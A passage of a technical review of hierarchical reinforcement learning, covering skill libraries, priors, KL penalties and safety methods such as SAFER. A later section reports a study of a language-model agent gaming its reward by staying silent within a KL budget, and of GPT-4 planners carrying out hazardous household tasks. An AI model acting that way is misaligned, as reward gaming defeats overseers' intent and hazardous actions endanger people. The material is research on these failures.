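Giving an agent fewer choices can therefore lead to a wider range of outcomes, as it also does with the two-legged robot. Over five time steps, the flat agent picks 30 torques and the agent with the most general skill picks seven numbers, but only the second gets over the hurdles. If a designer limits a robot's actions to keep it in one part of a building, and the remaining actions are good walking skills, the robot will leave that part sooner than a flat agent that can't yet walk.

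Skill length alone doesn't produce this effect. Yunis and colleagues also tested a library of latent skills, each ten steps long, and agents using it covered much less of the maze than agents using their 16 sequences. They suggest that a short list always offers clearly different options, whereas a continuous range of codes may contain many versions of nearly the same movement.

Wide coverage didn't guarantee success either. In a larger maze, two of the five runs explored well and still failed, and Yunis and colleagues suspect that the agent had trouble learning from what it found. More data can help the agent learn. In *Leveraging Skills from Unlabeled Prior Data for Efficient Online Exploration* (2024), Wilcoxson, Li and colleagues trained skills on recorded movements, froze them, and reused the recordings to train the high-level policy. Their program labels each recorded segment with the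 best-matching skill code and an optimistic estimate of the reward, so the policy can learn from the segment as if the agent had chosen that skill itself. They tested 42 tasks with sparse rewards and found that using the recordings in both stages was crucial for efficient exploration.

Coverage is easiest to interpret before the agent has learned anything on the new task. *Learning Transferable Motor Skills with Hierarchical Latent Mixture Policies* (2021) measured it then for a robot arm that had to stack objects. The untrained high-level policy already moved the arm towards useful situations, such as grasping an object, and in one episode it completed the stack by chance. When only a finished stack earned a reward, the agent with these skills was the only one that ever received one.

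### A robot with 21 joints

The trade-off also appeared when Gehring and colleagues repeated their tests for 100 million steps on a simulated humanoid, which has 21 joints and is harder to control. The humanoid's most general skill was controlled with ten numbers, while the flat agent had to set a target for every joint.

HSD-3 and the agent with the most general skill both made good progress on Hurdles, Stairs and PoleBalance. On Hurdles and Stairs, the most general skill was the best single skill, unlike on most of the two-legged robot's tasks. On Limbo, HSD-3 learned faster and scored higher by controlling only forward movement and lean. The agent with the most general skill also controlled those features and could have made the same movements, but it never discovered them.

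None of the agents with skills made much progress on Gaps or GoalWall. The flat agent scored above zero only on Stairs, where two runs climbed to the top and then fell. Gehring and colleagues call the humanoid study preliminary and acknowledge that their short list of features gave the agent a lot of prior knowledge.

*Unleashing Humanoid Reaching Potential via Real-world-Ready Skill Space*, a 2025 study of a humanoid that reaches for objects, raises doubts about HSD-3's way of choosing skills. The humanoid's high-level policy did better when it picked a point in a compact space of latent skills than when it picked a skill from a list and then set that skill's commands. The researchers suspect that jumps between skills on the list make learning harder.

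### How long a skill lasts

The length of skills involves a similar compromise. In theory, the best length depends on the environment, and experimental results are broadly consistent with this. Yunis and colleagues found that learning in the maze was harder with five-step skills than with ten-step skills.

Sharma and colleagues varied how far ahead the goals of the low-level policy lay, while the high-level policy always set a new goal every eight steps. A nearby goal lets the robot follow a curve precisely, but a small error in the goal then causes a large error in direction. Distant goals give smoother movement and make the robot cut corners. The table shows average scores over three runs for agents trained with goals at one distance, in time steps, and for MRS, which can choose among several distances:

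| Task | 16 steps | 32 steps | 64 steps | MRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, running | 484 | 329 | 511 | 866 |
| Four-legged robot, running | 701 | 791 | 729 | 925 |
| One-legged robot, hopping | 378 | 338 | 195 | 511 |

Each task has a different best distance, although the cheetah's scores for 16 and 64 steps are too close to tell apart. MRS beats every fixed distance by a wide margin, but switching between distances explains only part of its advantage. When Sharma and colleagues restricted fully trained MRS agents to one distance, the best distance came within 8% of the unrestricted score on seven of eight tasks. Training with several distances seems to have improved the individual skills, much as training on all 31 combinations improved the two-legged robot's most general skill.

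Other studies isolate the effect of duration by using agents that have no skill library. These agents choose a chunk of several basic actions, carry it out and then choose again, and they can learn any chunk. In *Reinforcement Learning with Action Chunking* (2025), a robot arm that acted in chunks paused less often early in training and moved its gripper through a wider range of positions than an arm that did not.

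*SEAR* (2026) identifies a drawback of fixed chunks. With chunks of $N$ steps, the policy makes a decision only in every $N$-th state. If all attempts begin in nearly the same place, there may be large areas where the policy rarely makes a decision, so it learns little about what to do there. The grid robot that always moved exactly five cells had the same problem. The remedy is similar as well, since the program cuts chunks short at random points.

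The best duration can also change during a single attempt. *Adaptive Q-Chunking for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that long chunks suit a robot arm while it moves through empty space, but that near an object it must react at every step because small errors on contact are hard to undo. But according to *Value-Guided Adaptive Action Chunking for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each new action can interrupt a movement that was going well, so longer chunks sometimes earn more reward even without counting the computation they save.

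### How many skills to include

In the maze experiments by Yunis and colleagues, libraries of more than 16 sequences made learning harder. Gehring and colleagues tried between 5 and 100 skills for the agent with DIAYN skills and got the best overall results with 10.

*AMPED* (2025), a method for learning varied skills without a task reward, gives figures for three simulated bodies. The scores are totals over four tasks for each body:

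| Body | 8 skills | 16 skills | 32 skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker | 2,891 | 3,021 | 3,038 |
| Four-legged robot | 2,066 | 3,010 | 1,623 |
| Robot arm | 555 | 581 | 506 |

Library size mattered a lot for the four-legged robot and hardly at all for the walker. The researchers ran their default of 16 skills ten times and the other sizes three times each. If they tuned the rest of the method for 16 skills, the comparison favours that size.

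The amount of information in each skill also matters. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Skills* (2025), the number of skills strongly affected performance when the vectors representing them were short, but made little difference when the vectors were long. A long vector can describe a movement in detail, so a few skills cover a lot and additional ones tend to duplicate them.

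Libraries learned from many tasks tend to contain both general and specialised skills. *Goal-Oriented Skill Abstraction for Offline Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that some skills served most tasks and others only a few. This imbalance made it harder to learn all the skills well, and the researchers reduced the problem by changing how often each skill appeared in the training data.

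## Ways to loosen a fixed library

Adding more skills brings back missing behaviour only if the designer foresees what a task will need. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to keep the head start that skills give an agent while letting it learn behaviour that no choice of existing skills can produce. Allowing such new behaviour usually weakens any earlier review of the library, because that review covered only what the existing skills do.

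### Basic actions beside the skills

The simplest change is to add the basic actions back to the library. *Augmenting Reinforcement Learning with Behavior Primitives for Diverse Manipulation Tasks* (Nasiriany, Liu and Zhu, 2021) did this for a simulated robot arm with a method called MAPLE. Its library has four hand-written skills: reaching, grasping, pushing and opening the gripper. Like the routines of Dalal and colleagues, most of them take settings, but none lasts longer than 20 time steps. A fifth entry carries out one basic action, such as a small movement of the gripper.

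At each decision, one network picks an entry and another picks its settings. Long skills usually make more progress per decision, so the agent learns to use them wherever they work, though nothing forces it to. The agent also receives a bonus for choosing settings that bring the gripper close to relevant objects.

The table gives success rates in per cent after training, averaged over five runs:

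| Task | Basic actions only | Skills only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Open a door | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Put a can in a compartment | 0 | 100 | 95 |
| Wipe a table | 18 | 42 | 42 |
| Stack two cubes | 38 | 99 | 98 |
| Fit a nut on a peg | 0 | 93 | 99 |
| Tidy up two objects | 0 | 100 | 91 |
| Insert a peg into a block | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Over all eight tasks, the agent with both skills and basic actions averages 90%, compared with 79% for the agent with skills alone. The whole difference comes from the task of inserting a peg. On the other seven tasks, the skills alone average 91% and the combination 89%. To insert the peg, the agent uses skills to grasp it and carry it to the hole, then basic actions to push it in. All eight tasks gave dense rewards, so the experiment doesn't show how well the combination works when reward is rare.

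If the library includes basic actions, an agent can in principle learn behavior that its other skills don't cover, but in practice it may still fail to. When Nasiriany and colleagues removed either the reaching or the grasping skill, the agent failed to put the can in its compartment, even though basic actions are enough to reach and grasp. They conclude that basic actions can fill small gaps in a library but not gaps that take many steps to fill.

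The four routines don't change, so an earlier review of each one remains correct. A reviewer can also see from the log when the agent switches to basic actions, and therefore which parts of the behaviour nobody has checked. With the peg, the unchecked part is where the robot presses one object against another. *Impedance Primitive-augmented Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Sequential Tasks* (2025) extends MAPLE with skills that control how stiffly the arm responds to contact, which would bring some of this behaviour back into the library. In 2026, *APC-RL* applied MAPLE's idea to frozen flow networks.

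### A correction added to each skill

Sometimes a skill is almost right. A robot that has learned to push a light block may push a heavy one too weakly, although the direction and timing are fine. A residual policy handles this by adding a learned correction $\delta_t$ to each basic action that the skill outputs:

$$a_t = a^{\text{skill}}_t + \delta_t$$

A residual policy corrects the actions of a frozen skill and is trained alongside the high-level policy. *Residual Skill Policies* (2022) uses this method on a simulated seven-joint arm, in tasks that each differ physically from the environment the skills came from. Because a residual policy changes the frozen network's output, rather than its input noise as steering does, it can produce actions the network never would.

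The larger the correction is allowed to be, the less of the original restriction remains. If the skill outputs 0.3 and the correction can't exceed 0.1 in either direction, the action lies between 0.2 and 0.4, and −0.3 is still impossible in that state. If the correction can be as large as the full range of actions, it can cancel the skill completely, and every action is possible.

Small corrections also add up. A shift of one millimetre per time step moves the gripper ten centimetres in 100 steps, which may be enough to knock over a glass the original skill would have missed. A reviewer who has approved the skill therefore knows roughly what each action will be, but not where the arm will end up. To make the old review useful again, someone would have to test the skill under the worst corrections the limit allows.

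### Training the skills further

An agent can also fine-tune a skill, which means training the skill itself further instead of correcting it from outside. The skill is then limited only by what its network can represent. But early in a new task, when the agent has seen hardly any reward, its estimates of which actions are good are mostly wrong, and updates based on them can ruin the skill before it has been of any use.

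In *SkillS*, Vezzani, Tirumala and colleagues (2022) compared two ways to reuse an earlier skill. A simulated arm had to place a green cube on a yellow one and received a reward only for a finished stack. Two agents started with the same skill. One kept it frozen and trained a new component next to it, while the other trained the skill directly. The second agent did much worse, apparently because it forgot what it had already learned.

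Rewards and algorithms both affect this result. With dense rewards, every method Vezzani and colleagues tried, including fine-tuning, could learn to lift and stack. In a task where a small humanoid had to score a goal, fine-tuning became more stable with an algorithm designed for learning from stored data, perhaps because such algorithms tend to keep a policy close to its earlier behavior. Patil and colleagues report success in retraining whole robot policies, which also suggests that a good algorithm can avoid the early collapse.

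Fine-tuning a skill undermines an earlier review more than the other changes do, because it is easy to overlook. The skill may still be labelled "grasp", and the log looks the same. But one set of network weights produces all of the skill's behaviour, so training on a new task can change what the robot does in situations that never came up in that task. Reviewers would have to retest the whole skill.

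### A new policy trained on the skills' experience

The main method in *SkillS* freezes the old skills and uses them to collect data. A high-level policy, the scheduler, picks one of the frozen skills or a single new skill and decides how long to run it, from 10 to 100 steps. The new skill is an ordinary low-level policy that starts untrained. At first the scheduler nearly always picks 100 steps, so the robot tries each skill for long enough to find out what it does.

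The program stores every state, basic action and reward, whichever skill was running. The new skill learns from all this data, so it can learn to grasp from attempts in which a frozen skill did the grasping. After training, the researchers run the new skill for the whole task, without the scheduler or the frozen skills.

This is close to the shadow-agent test that would show whether a frozen library is needed only for collecting data, except that the new skill also collects some of the data. In one experiment the scheduler ignored the new skill at first, began to choose it more often after roughly 2,000 episodes, and eventually used it more than any other skill.

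For the stacking task, the library had four frozen skills: reaching for the green cube, raising the arm with closed fingers, lifting the green cube, and holding it above the yellow one. Over five runs, the new skill by itself did best. The scheduler did worse when it could use the new skill, and worse still with only the frozen skills. Vezzani and colleagues plot these results without giving success rates. The reward required the robot to let go of the cube and move its gripper away, but none of the four skills had been trained with opening the gripper as its goal. The frozen library probably lacked this movement, as PARROT's grasping data did.

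The new skill can take any action, but the library still determines most of what it learns from. When the library contained only irrelevant skills, such as reaching for the wrong cube, the agent learned nothing. Larger libraries lowered performance on the hardest task, stacking three cubes, perhaps because the scheduler had too many combinations to search.

The final robot runs none of the original skills, so a review of those skills covers none of its behaviour. The review also covers only part of training, because the new skill increasingly controls the robot as training goes on. The final policy performs better than the frozen library allowed, but it is a single flat policy that produces no log of named skills.

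### Skills as teachers

Another way to end up with an unrestricted policy is to let a flat agent act from the start and use the frozen skills only as teachers. In kickstarting, the agent (the student) chooses its own basic actions but pays a penalty for acting differently from the teachers. Matthews, Samvelyan and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Kickstarting for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, added a network that decides in each state how much each teacher counts. The penalty is

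$$\ell = \lambda\, H\!\left(\sum_k w_k(s)\,\pi_k(\cdot \mid s),\ \pi(\cdot \mid s)\right)$$

where $\pi$ is the student's policy, $\pi_k$ is teacher $k$, and $w_k(s)$ is that teacher's weight. $H$ is the cross-entropy, which is low when the student gives a high probability to the actions that the weighted teachers favour. Over the first 10 million of 200 million steps, $\lambda$ falls from 10 to 1. It doesn't fall to zero, because Matthews and colleagues found that ordinary kickstarting then suffered occasional huge drops in performance.

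They tested the method on eight tasks in NetHack, a dungeon game with many kinds of monsters and objects. The agent received 1 for completing a task and −1 for failing, and there were 16 teachers in total, each trained for a skill such as picking up an item or putting on armour. Average success rates were as follows:

| Method | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Flat agent without teachers | almost 0 |
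| Frozen skills only | 32 |
| Kickstarting with equal weights | 41 |
| Hierarchical kickstarting | 56 |

The 32% may be an underestimate of what a frozen library can do, because the agent with frozen skills chose a new one at every time step and so lost the advantage of decisions that last several steps. It still did best on a task where the right weapon changed from one attempt to the next. None of the methods solved a task in which the agent had to cross a lake full of sea monsters.

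The Medusa task is the clearest example of how a student can recover missing behaviour. The agent has to blindfold itself with a towel and then find the stairs without looking at Medusa. The researchers had mistakenly trained the skill for walking blind on an agent blinded by a potion, which produces different observations from a towel, so the skill was useless. The agent with frozen skills made no progress, but the student learned to walk blind by itself.

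While the agent was walking, nearly all the weight was on the teacher for putting things on. Matthews and colleagues think the network picks whichever teacher comes closest to what the student is already doing. The weights don't control the agent's actions, so a reviewer who read them as a log of skills would wrongly think the agent was getting dressed. A review of the teachers doesn't apply to the student either.

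The remaining penalty for differing from the teachers can also hinder the student. In a task with a locked door, adding an irrelevant skill stopped the student from ever finding the reward. The penalty fell almost to zero, which means the student had copied its teachers almost perfectly. Across the tasks, adding a useless skill hurt the student more than removing a useful one, whereas a missing skill hurt the agent with frozen skills more.

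### A penalty for unusual skills

The student in NetHack is penalised for unusual basic actions, whereas SPiRL penalises a high-level policy for unusual choices of skill. The method, introduced in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning with Learned Skill Priors* (Pertsch, Lee and Lim, 2020), starts from recorded behaviour without rewards or labels. One network learns to turn a code of ten numbers into a fixed-length sequence of actions. A second network, the skill prior, learns to predict from the current state which codes fit the recordings. If a robot is holding a kettle, for example, the prior should give a higher probability to lifting than to sweeping.

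For each new task, the high-level policy $\pi$ learns to maximise

$$J = E\left[\sum_t \tilde{r}(s_t, z_t) - \alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\right]$$

Here $\tilde{r}$ is the total reward while skill $z_t$ runs, $p$ is the prior, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the penalty. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy departs from the prior. For a list of skills it is

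$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,p) = \sum_z \pi(z)\,\log\frac{\pi(z)}{p(z)}$$

For continuous codes, an integral replaces the sum. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are the same, and large if the policy often picks skills that have low probability under the prior. If the policy picks a skill whose prior probability is zero, the divergence is infinite. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

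In one experiment, a simulated robot had to stack as many blocks as it could. The recordings showed random stacking with five blocks, while the new task had eleven. The agent with the prior stacked 3.5 blocks on average, while the best other method stacked 1.5. An agent with the same frozen skills but no prior rarely stacked any. Even when half the recordings consisted of random actions, the agent with the prior stacked 2.0 blocks.

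The penalty must stay in place throughout learning. Pertsch and colleagues tried starting the policy as a copy of the prior and training it without the penalty. The standard learning algorithm they used rewards variety in the choice of skills, so the policy quickly drifted from the prior and learned much more slowly.

A prior helps most when it depends on the state. Vezzani and colleagues trained a humanoid to get up and then walk, and penalized it for departing from an equal mixture of all its skills. It did worse than a humanoid that learned from scratch. One likely reason is that the mixture pulled it towards walking just as strongly when it was lying on the floor as when it was standing.

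Unlike the earlier methods, SPiRL doesn't bring back behaviour that the skills leave out, because the network that turns codes into actions stays frozen and the program keeps each number in a code between −2 and 2. The prior replaces a decision about which skills to include with a preference that changes from state to state, so an earlier review of the skills applies as much as it did without the prior. The frozen network may also explain why SPiRL stopped improving after one or two subtasks in Dalal and colleagues' kitchen.

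Several later methods change the prior or how the agent uses it. *Skill-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning Acceleration from Heterogeneous Demonstrations* (2024) describes ASPiRe, which gives different weights to priors from different datasets, and SkiMo, which plans with a model of what each skill will do.

### How the size of the penalty works

Suppose a robot can deliver a plastic cup with one of two skills. The recordings nearly always show carrying, so the prior is 0.99 for carrying and 0.01 for throwing. The reward counts only speed: 0 for carrying and 1 for throwing. For a single choice like this, *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the policy that best balances reward and penalty:

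$$\pi^*(z) \propto p(z)\, e^{R(z)/\alpha}$$

The policy multiplies each prior probability by a factor that grows exponentially with reward, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the same formula as updating a prior belief, with the reward as the evidence. For the cup, it gives these results:

| Penalty size $\alpha$ | Probability of throwing | KL divergence in nats |
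|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 6.9% | 0.08 |
| 0.2 | 60% | 2.1 |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 4.6 |

The robot switches from mostly carrying to mostly throwing at about $\alpha = 0.22$. Only the ratio of reward to $\alpha$ matters, so a reward of 10 at $\alpha = 1$ has the same effect as a reward of 1 at $\alpha = 0.1$. A designer who doesn't know how large the rewards will be can't tell how strong the restriction is at a given $\alpha$.

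SPiRL avoids this problem by setting a target for the divergence and adjusting $\alpha$ to meet it. Pertsch and colleagues used a target of 1 for the maze and 5 for the robot tasks. In the cup example, a target of 1 would let the robot throw about 36% of the time, and a target of 5 would let it throw every time, since always throwing gives a divergence of only $\log 100$, or about 4.6 nats.

A prior rules out throwing regardless of the penalty's size only if it gives throwing a probability of exactly zero, which makes the limit a hard one. SPiRL's prior is a normal distribution, so it doesn't rule out any code within the allowed range.

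When the robot makes a series of choices, each one also affects later rewards and penalties. *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors* (2025) proves that, with a finite number of actions, a standard learning procedure still reaches the policy with the best balance, meaning the highest reward minus penalty. This guarantee doesn't stop the robot from throwing if throwing gives the best balance.

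### When the prior imitates people

Pertsch and colleagues suggest that a prior learned from human demonstrations could make exploration safer, for example in self-driving cars, by guiding the agent towards skills that don't endanger anyone. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024), Cohen, Bengio and colleagues argue that a KL penalty isn't reliable for this purpose. Their main concern is language models, which developers often train with a penalty for departing from a model that imitates human text.

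Their argument starts from the difference between people and the model that imitates them. Suppose people never throw cups, but the model, which has seen only a limited number of deliveries, gives throwing a probability of 1%. A robot that always throws is infinitely far from the people, but the penalty measures only its distance from the model, which is 4.6 nats.

More recordings of cup deliveries would fix this example, so Cohen and colleagues turn to situations that have never occurred. They consider an ideal imitator that keeps every computable explanation of human behaviour and weights each one by its length, with every additional bit halving the weight. One explanation might be "people act as they always have". Another is "people act as they always have until some event happens for the first time, and then do whatever maximises the reward". The two make identical predictions until the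 event happens, so no amount of data from before then can raise the weight of the first relative to the second.

The second explanation is longer, but perhaps not by much, because "maximise the reward" is a short instruction. If it takes 100 extra bits, the imitator gives it at least about $2^{-100}$ of the weight of the first. An agent that waits for the event and then follows the second explanation adds about 69 nats of divergence ($100 \times \log 2$), and does so only once. Averaged over a million later actions, that is 0.00007 nats per action, so a limit on the average divergence per action would hardly restrict this behaviour.

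As data accumulates, fewer simple events remain that have never happened. Those that remain take longer to describe, so the penalty rises, but Cohen and colleagues prove that it rises extremely slowly.

This causes harm only if near-maximal reward requires harmful behaviour, the agent is capable enough to find that behaviour, the total divergence it is allowed is large enough for it to switch, and a simple new event occurs. The imitator is also an idealisation that no computer can run exactly, which Cohen and colleagues name as the main limitation of their negative results. SPiRL's prior is much cruder, and its frozen skills can't produce arbitrary behaviour, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to it. The cup example still applies to SPiRL because it requires only a prior that gives some probability to things people never do.

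Cohen and colleagues also tested part of the argument with Mixtral, an openly available language model. An agent played the teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral played the student. The agent received a higher reward when another model rated the student's replies as more positive. A fixed KL budget for the whole conversation limited how far the agent could depart from how Mixtral would have written the teacher's part.

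With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and its empty replies counted as neutral, which earned the agent half the maximum reward. The agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit more empty replies into the conversation. The first few silences used most of the budget. After that, Mixtral predicted more silence, so staying silent used almost none of what was left.

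With 10 nats the agent did the same, though less consistently. A budget of 10 nats lets an agent always do something the model would do in roughly one in 22,000 conversations ($e^{10} \approx 22{,}026$). Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence. If they are right, the agent was within 10 nats of the model but more than 10 nats from the people the model imitates.

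Another language model compared transcripts and chose the original model's over those of the agent with 20 nats 89% of the time. It also chose the agent with 10 nats over the one with 20 about 82% of the time, so a tighter limit did help. The experiment doesn't show that reward-maximising behaviour is generally simple enough for an agent to reach using few nats, because the simplicity of silence doesn't come from maximising reward. The researchers also left out one of the four runs with 10 nats because that agent had learned to earn much less reward.

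Cohen and colleagues show that total variation distance, a common alternative to KL divergence, is worse. It leads the agent to put extra probability only on reward-maximising actions, even if the prior imitates people perfectly. KL divergence at least keeps an action impossible if its prior probability is zero.

One proposed imitator considers every model of human behavior that is still plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose three plausible models put the probability of throwing at 1%, 0.1% and 0%, and carrying is the only alternative. The imitator gives throwing 0% and carrying 99%, and asks a person for help the remaining 1% of the time. If one of the plausible models is correct, anything people never do gets a probability of zero, and a limited KL budget excludes it completely.

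This brings back a hard limit, set by demonstrations instead of a list of skills, and the drawback that the agent can't discover a useful action that people never take. The agent asks for help less often over time under the theory's assumptions, but Cohen and colleagues reported no experiments because nobody knew how to compute such an imitator efficiently.

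## Whether a fixed library prevents harm

Cohen and colleagues' cautious imitator keeps a robot from harmful actions by excluding actions that people never take. A fixed library seems to offer the same protection more simply, since the robot can use only skills that people have approved. How much protection it gives depends on what people check when they approve a skill.

### The argument for acceptable behaviour

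Suppose a household robot has skills for fetching, carrying, wiping and switching appliances on and off. Its owners have watched each skill and have no objection to any of them. The argument that the robot will then behave acceptably has four premises:

1. Each skill is acceptable in the situations where people reviewed it.
2. A skill that is acceptable there is acceptable wherever else the robot can start it.
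3. If every skill in a sequence is acceptable, so is the whole sequence.
4. The robot can act only by running skills from the library.

It follows that everything the robot can do is acceptable. The argument is valid, and much of its appeal is that the reward doesn't appear in it. If the premises are true, the owners can train the robot on a badly chosen reward and get, at worst, a robot that does nothing useful. (Even that is harmful if the robot's job is to bring somebody their medicine.)

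A designer can make the last premise true by freezing the skills, switching off random noise in the low-level policy, and leaving out basic actions and learned corrections. The other three premises depend partly on the home where the robot works, and each can be false.

### A skill that does harm by itself

A skill for putting plates away might break one plate in 200. If the owners watch it put away 20 plates, there is about a 90% chance ($0.995^{20}$) that they see none break and approve the skill. A robot that puts away 30 plates a day would then break about one a week.

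Testing only the finished robot can make faults in its skills harder to find. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a high-level policy may learn strange behaviour to compensate for an unreliable skill, and recommends measuring each skill's success separately. For example, a robot whose grip often slips might learn to grasp everything twice, and its owners would notice only that it is slow. Some skills are harmful because their supplier intended them to be, which is a risk for agents that download skills from strangers.

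Skills that an agent discovers without a task reward need more checking because nobody chose them. In *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models*, Yang, Moerland and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated cheetah with METRA, a method that rewards skills for reaching states that take a long time to travel between. The cheetah flipped over in more than 70% of test episodes. Flipping could damage a real robot, but METRA's reward has no term for damage.

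### Why safe demonstrations may not be enough

Slack, Chow and colleagues (2022) argue in *SAFER* that learning skills only from safe demonstrations can make unsafe actions more likely. The network learns to give the demonstrated actions high probability, but nothing in its training specifically teaches it to give unsafe actions low probability, and networks of this kind sometimes give unfamiliar data a higher probability than familiar data. Slack and colleagues found that PARROT's invertible network gave high probability to many unsafe actions that were not in its training data.

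Whether an action is unsafe depends on the task. In one example from Slack and colleagues, a household robot can safely drop a sponge but not a cast-iron pot while cooking. Writing a rule for every such case is difficult, so they assume that a large set of recordings is available in which each action is labeled by whether it broke a safety rule.

Their method, SAFER, adds a second input to PARROT's kind of network. The action becomes $a = f(z; s, c)$, where $z$ is the code that the high-level policy picks, $s$ is the current camera image and $c$ is the safety variable, a short vector that describes what is dangerous in the present surroundings. A separate network estimates $c$ from the last 16 images, which may show an obstacle that the current image doesn't. The two networks learn together by maximising

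$$E_{c \sim q(\cdot \mid \Lambda)}\left[\log p(a_{\text{safe}} \mid s, c) - \lambda \log p(a_{\text{unsafe}} \mid s, c)\right] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(c \mid \Lambda)\,\|\,p(c)\big)$$

Here $\Lambda$ is the window of recent images, $q$ is the estimated distribution of the safety variable $c$, and $p(c)$ is a fixed starting distribution for it. The objective is contrastive because the first term makes safe recorded actions more probable and the second makes unsafe ones less probable. The KL divergence keeps $q$ close to $p(c)$, and Slack and colleagues found that training became unstable without this term.

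They derived this objective from the stricter requirement that an unsafe action's likelihood rarely exceed a threshold $\epsilon$. By Markov's inequality, the probability that it does is at most its average likelihood divided by $\epsilon$, so reducing the average lowers this bound. For numerical reasons, they replaced the likelihood with its logarithm, which weakens the connection to the original requirement. The logarithm also has no lower limit, so training can keep improving the objective by making an already improbable action even less probable. If this term starts to diverge, the program freezes it.

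### The bound on skill codes

An invertible network has a code even for unsafe actions, so SAFER also restricts the high-level policy to codes whose numbers all lie between $-\eta$ and $\eta$. Slack and colleagues offer a proof that some $\eta$ leaves only safe actions. They assume that every state has a safe action and that the trained network makes every safe action much more probable than every unsafe one. They conclude that the unsafe actions must have codes further from zero, because codes near zero are the most probable.

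That conclusion doesn't follow from the proof's assumptions. Suppose a robot is driving towards a sleeping cat. In the safe recordings, it passes on the left half the time and on the right half the time, and never goes straight. A perfectly trained network makes both swerves probable and going straight very improbable, as the proof assumes. But if the code and the steering angle are single numbers, and the network is continuous and invertible, the angle must steadily increase or decrease as the code increases. Codes on one side of zero then produce left turns, codes on the other side produce right turns, and zero sends the robot straight into the cat, so every range of codes around zero includes the collision. With more numbers per code, the network could arrange the actions differently, but the assumptions don't require it to.

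Slack and colleagues choose $\eta$ from data. They convert the recorded actions into codes and shrink the range until at most a chosen share of the actions inside it are unsafe. When they drew random codes from ranges meant to allow 0%, 15%, 30% or 45% unsafe actions, the measured shares agreed well with these limits. But a trained high-level policy doesn't choose codes at random, so even with a 15% limit, it can learn to use unsafe actions far more than 15% of the time if they earn more reward.

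### SAFER's grasping experiments

The board game Operation, in which players lift objects out of holes without touching the sides, inspired the experiments. A simulated arm had to take an object out of a box, and every time step in which it touched the box counted as a violation. The agent received a reward of −1 per step until it succeeded and 1 when it did. Slack and colleagues built 40 such tasks, recorded a million steps with a noisy scripted controller, and tested on six of the harder tasks. Each agent practised for 50,000 steps. The flat agent used SAC, and PARROT learned only from recordings that were both safe and successful.

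| Task | Success (%), flat | Success (%), PARROT | Success (%), SAFER | Violations, flat | Violations, PARROT | Violations, SAFER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 21 | 2,045 | 6,332 | 610 |
| 2 | 0 | 13 | 87 | 876 | 307 | 51 |
| 3 | 0 | 26 | 89 | 1,055 | 13 | 10 |
| 4 | 0 | 16 | 28 | 2,736 | 541 | 455 |
| 5 | 0 | 34 | 54 | 2,188 | 2,414 | 1,707 |
| 6 | 2 | 6 | 83 | 756 | 932 | 7 |

PARROT touched the box more often than the flat agent on three of the six tasks, though the difference was large only on task 1. A frozen network trained on safe behaviour therefore doesn't reliably prevent accidents. PARROT's violations were concentrated early in training, when the agent mostly takes actions to which the network assigns high probability, as one would expect from Slack and colleagues' argument.

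SAFER had the highest success rate and the fewest violations on every task, though on tasks 3 and 4 its violation counts are too close to PARROT's to distinguish. It touched the box in about 0.9% of all steps, compared with 3.5% for PARROT and 3.2% for the flat agent. A version with the safety variable but without the contrastive term succeeded in 13% of attempts on average and touched the box in 6.2% of steps. Without the safety variable, SAFER never reached 10% success on the two tasks where the researchers tested this version. Adding unsafe recordings to PARROT's training data didn't work either, because PARROT imitated them.

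An agent that took 90% of its actions from SAFER's network and the rest from a flat policy had the most violations, at 7.7% of steps. SAFER's low violation count must therefore depend partly on which codes the high-level policy learned to choose. In these tasks, an arm that hits the box probably takes longer to remove the object, so the reward may have favoured safe codes. The experiments don't include a task in which touching the box is the quickest way to succeed.

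### A harmless skill in the wrong situation

Switching on a microwave is harmless if it contains soup and dangerous if it contains a whole egg. The skill's movements are the same in both cases, so training the low-level policy carefully cannot prevent the harm unless that policy can tell what is in the microwave. The routines that Dalal and colleagues wrote for their robot arm cannot tell, because they use only the state of the robot.

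*SafeAgentBench* (Yin, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tested this kind of failure in simulated homes. Its agents were planners based on language models, not reinforcement learning agents, but they too could act only through a fixed library of 17 high-level actions, which hand-written code turned into movements. One hazardous instruction was to put eggs in the microwave and turn it on.

Of nine planners using GPT-4, six refused none of the 300 detailed hazardous tasks, and the most cautious refused 10%. The planner best at carrying them out caused the harmful result 60% of the time. GPT-4 is an old model, so these refusal rates are weak evidence of what a current robot would do. The finding that 17 ordinary household actions are enough to cause fires and breakages doesn't depend on the model.

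A designer could make some of these tasks impossible by removing skills from the library, such as the action for breaking objects. But a kitchen robot would be of little use if it couldn't pick things up and switch on appliances. The alternative is to check each use of a skill. Yin and colleagues had GPT-4 inspect every planned step and stop the robot if the step looked unsafe. This did not make the robots significantly safer without also making them worse at planning.

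### Harmless skills that do harm in sequence

A robot that turns on the stove to cook a potato and then goes to water a plant has done two things its owners want, but it has left the stove on unattended. Yin and colleagues built 50 long tasks of this type, each with a safety condition such as turning off the burner within two steps of turning it on. The planner with the best record completed 70% of the tasks safely and 11% unsafely, and failed to complete the rest. Another completed 49% safely and 28% unsafely, so more than a third of its completions were unsafe.

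*IS-Bench* (2025) focuses on hazards that the robot creates as it works and has to remove in the right order. The vision-language agents it tested completed fewer than 40% of the tasks safely.

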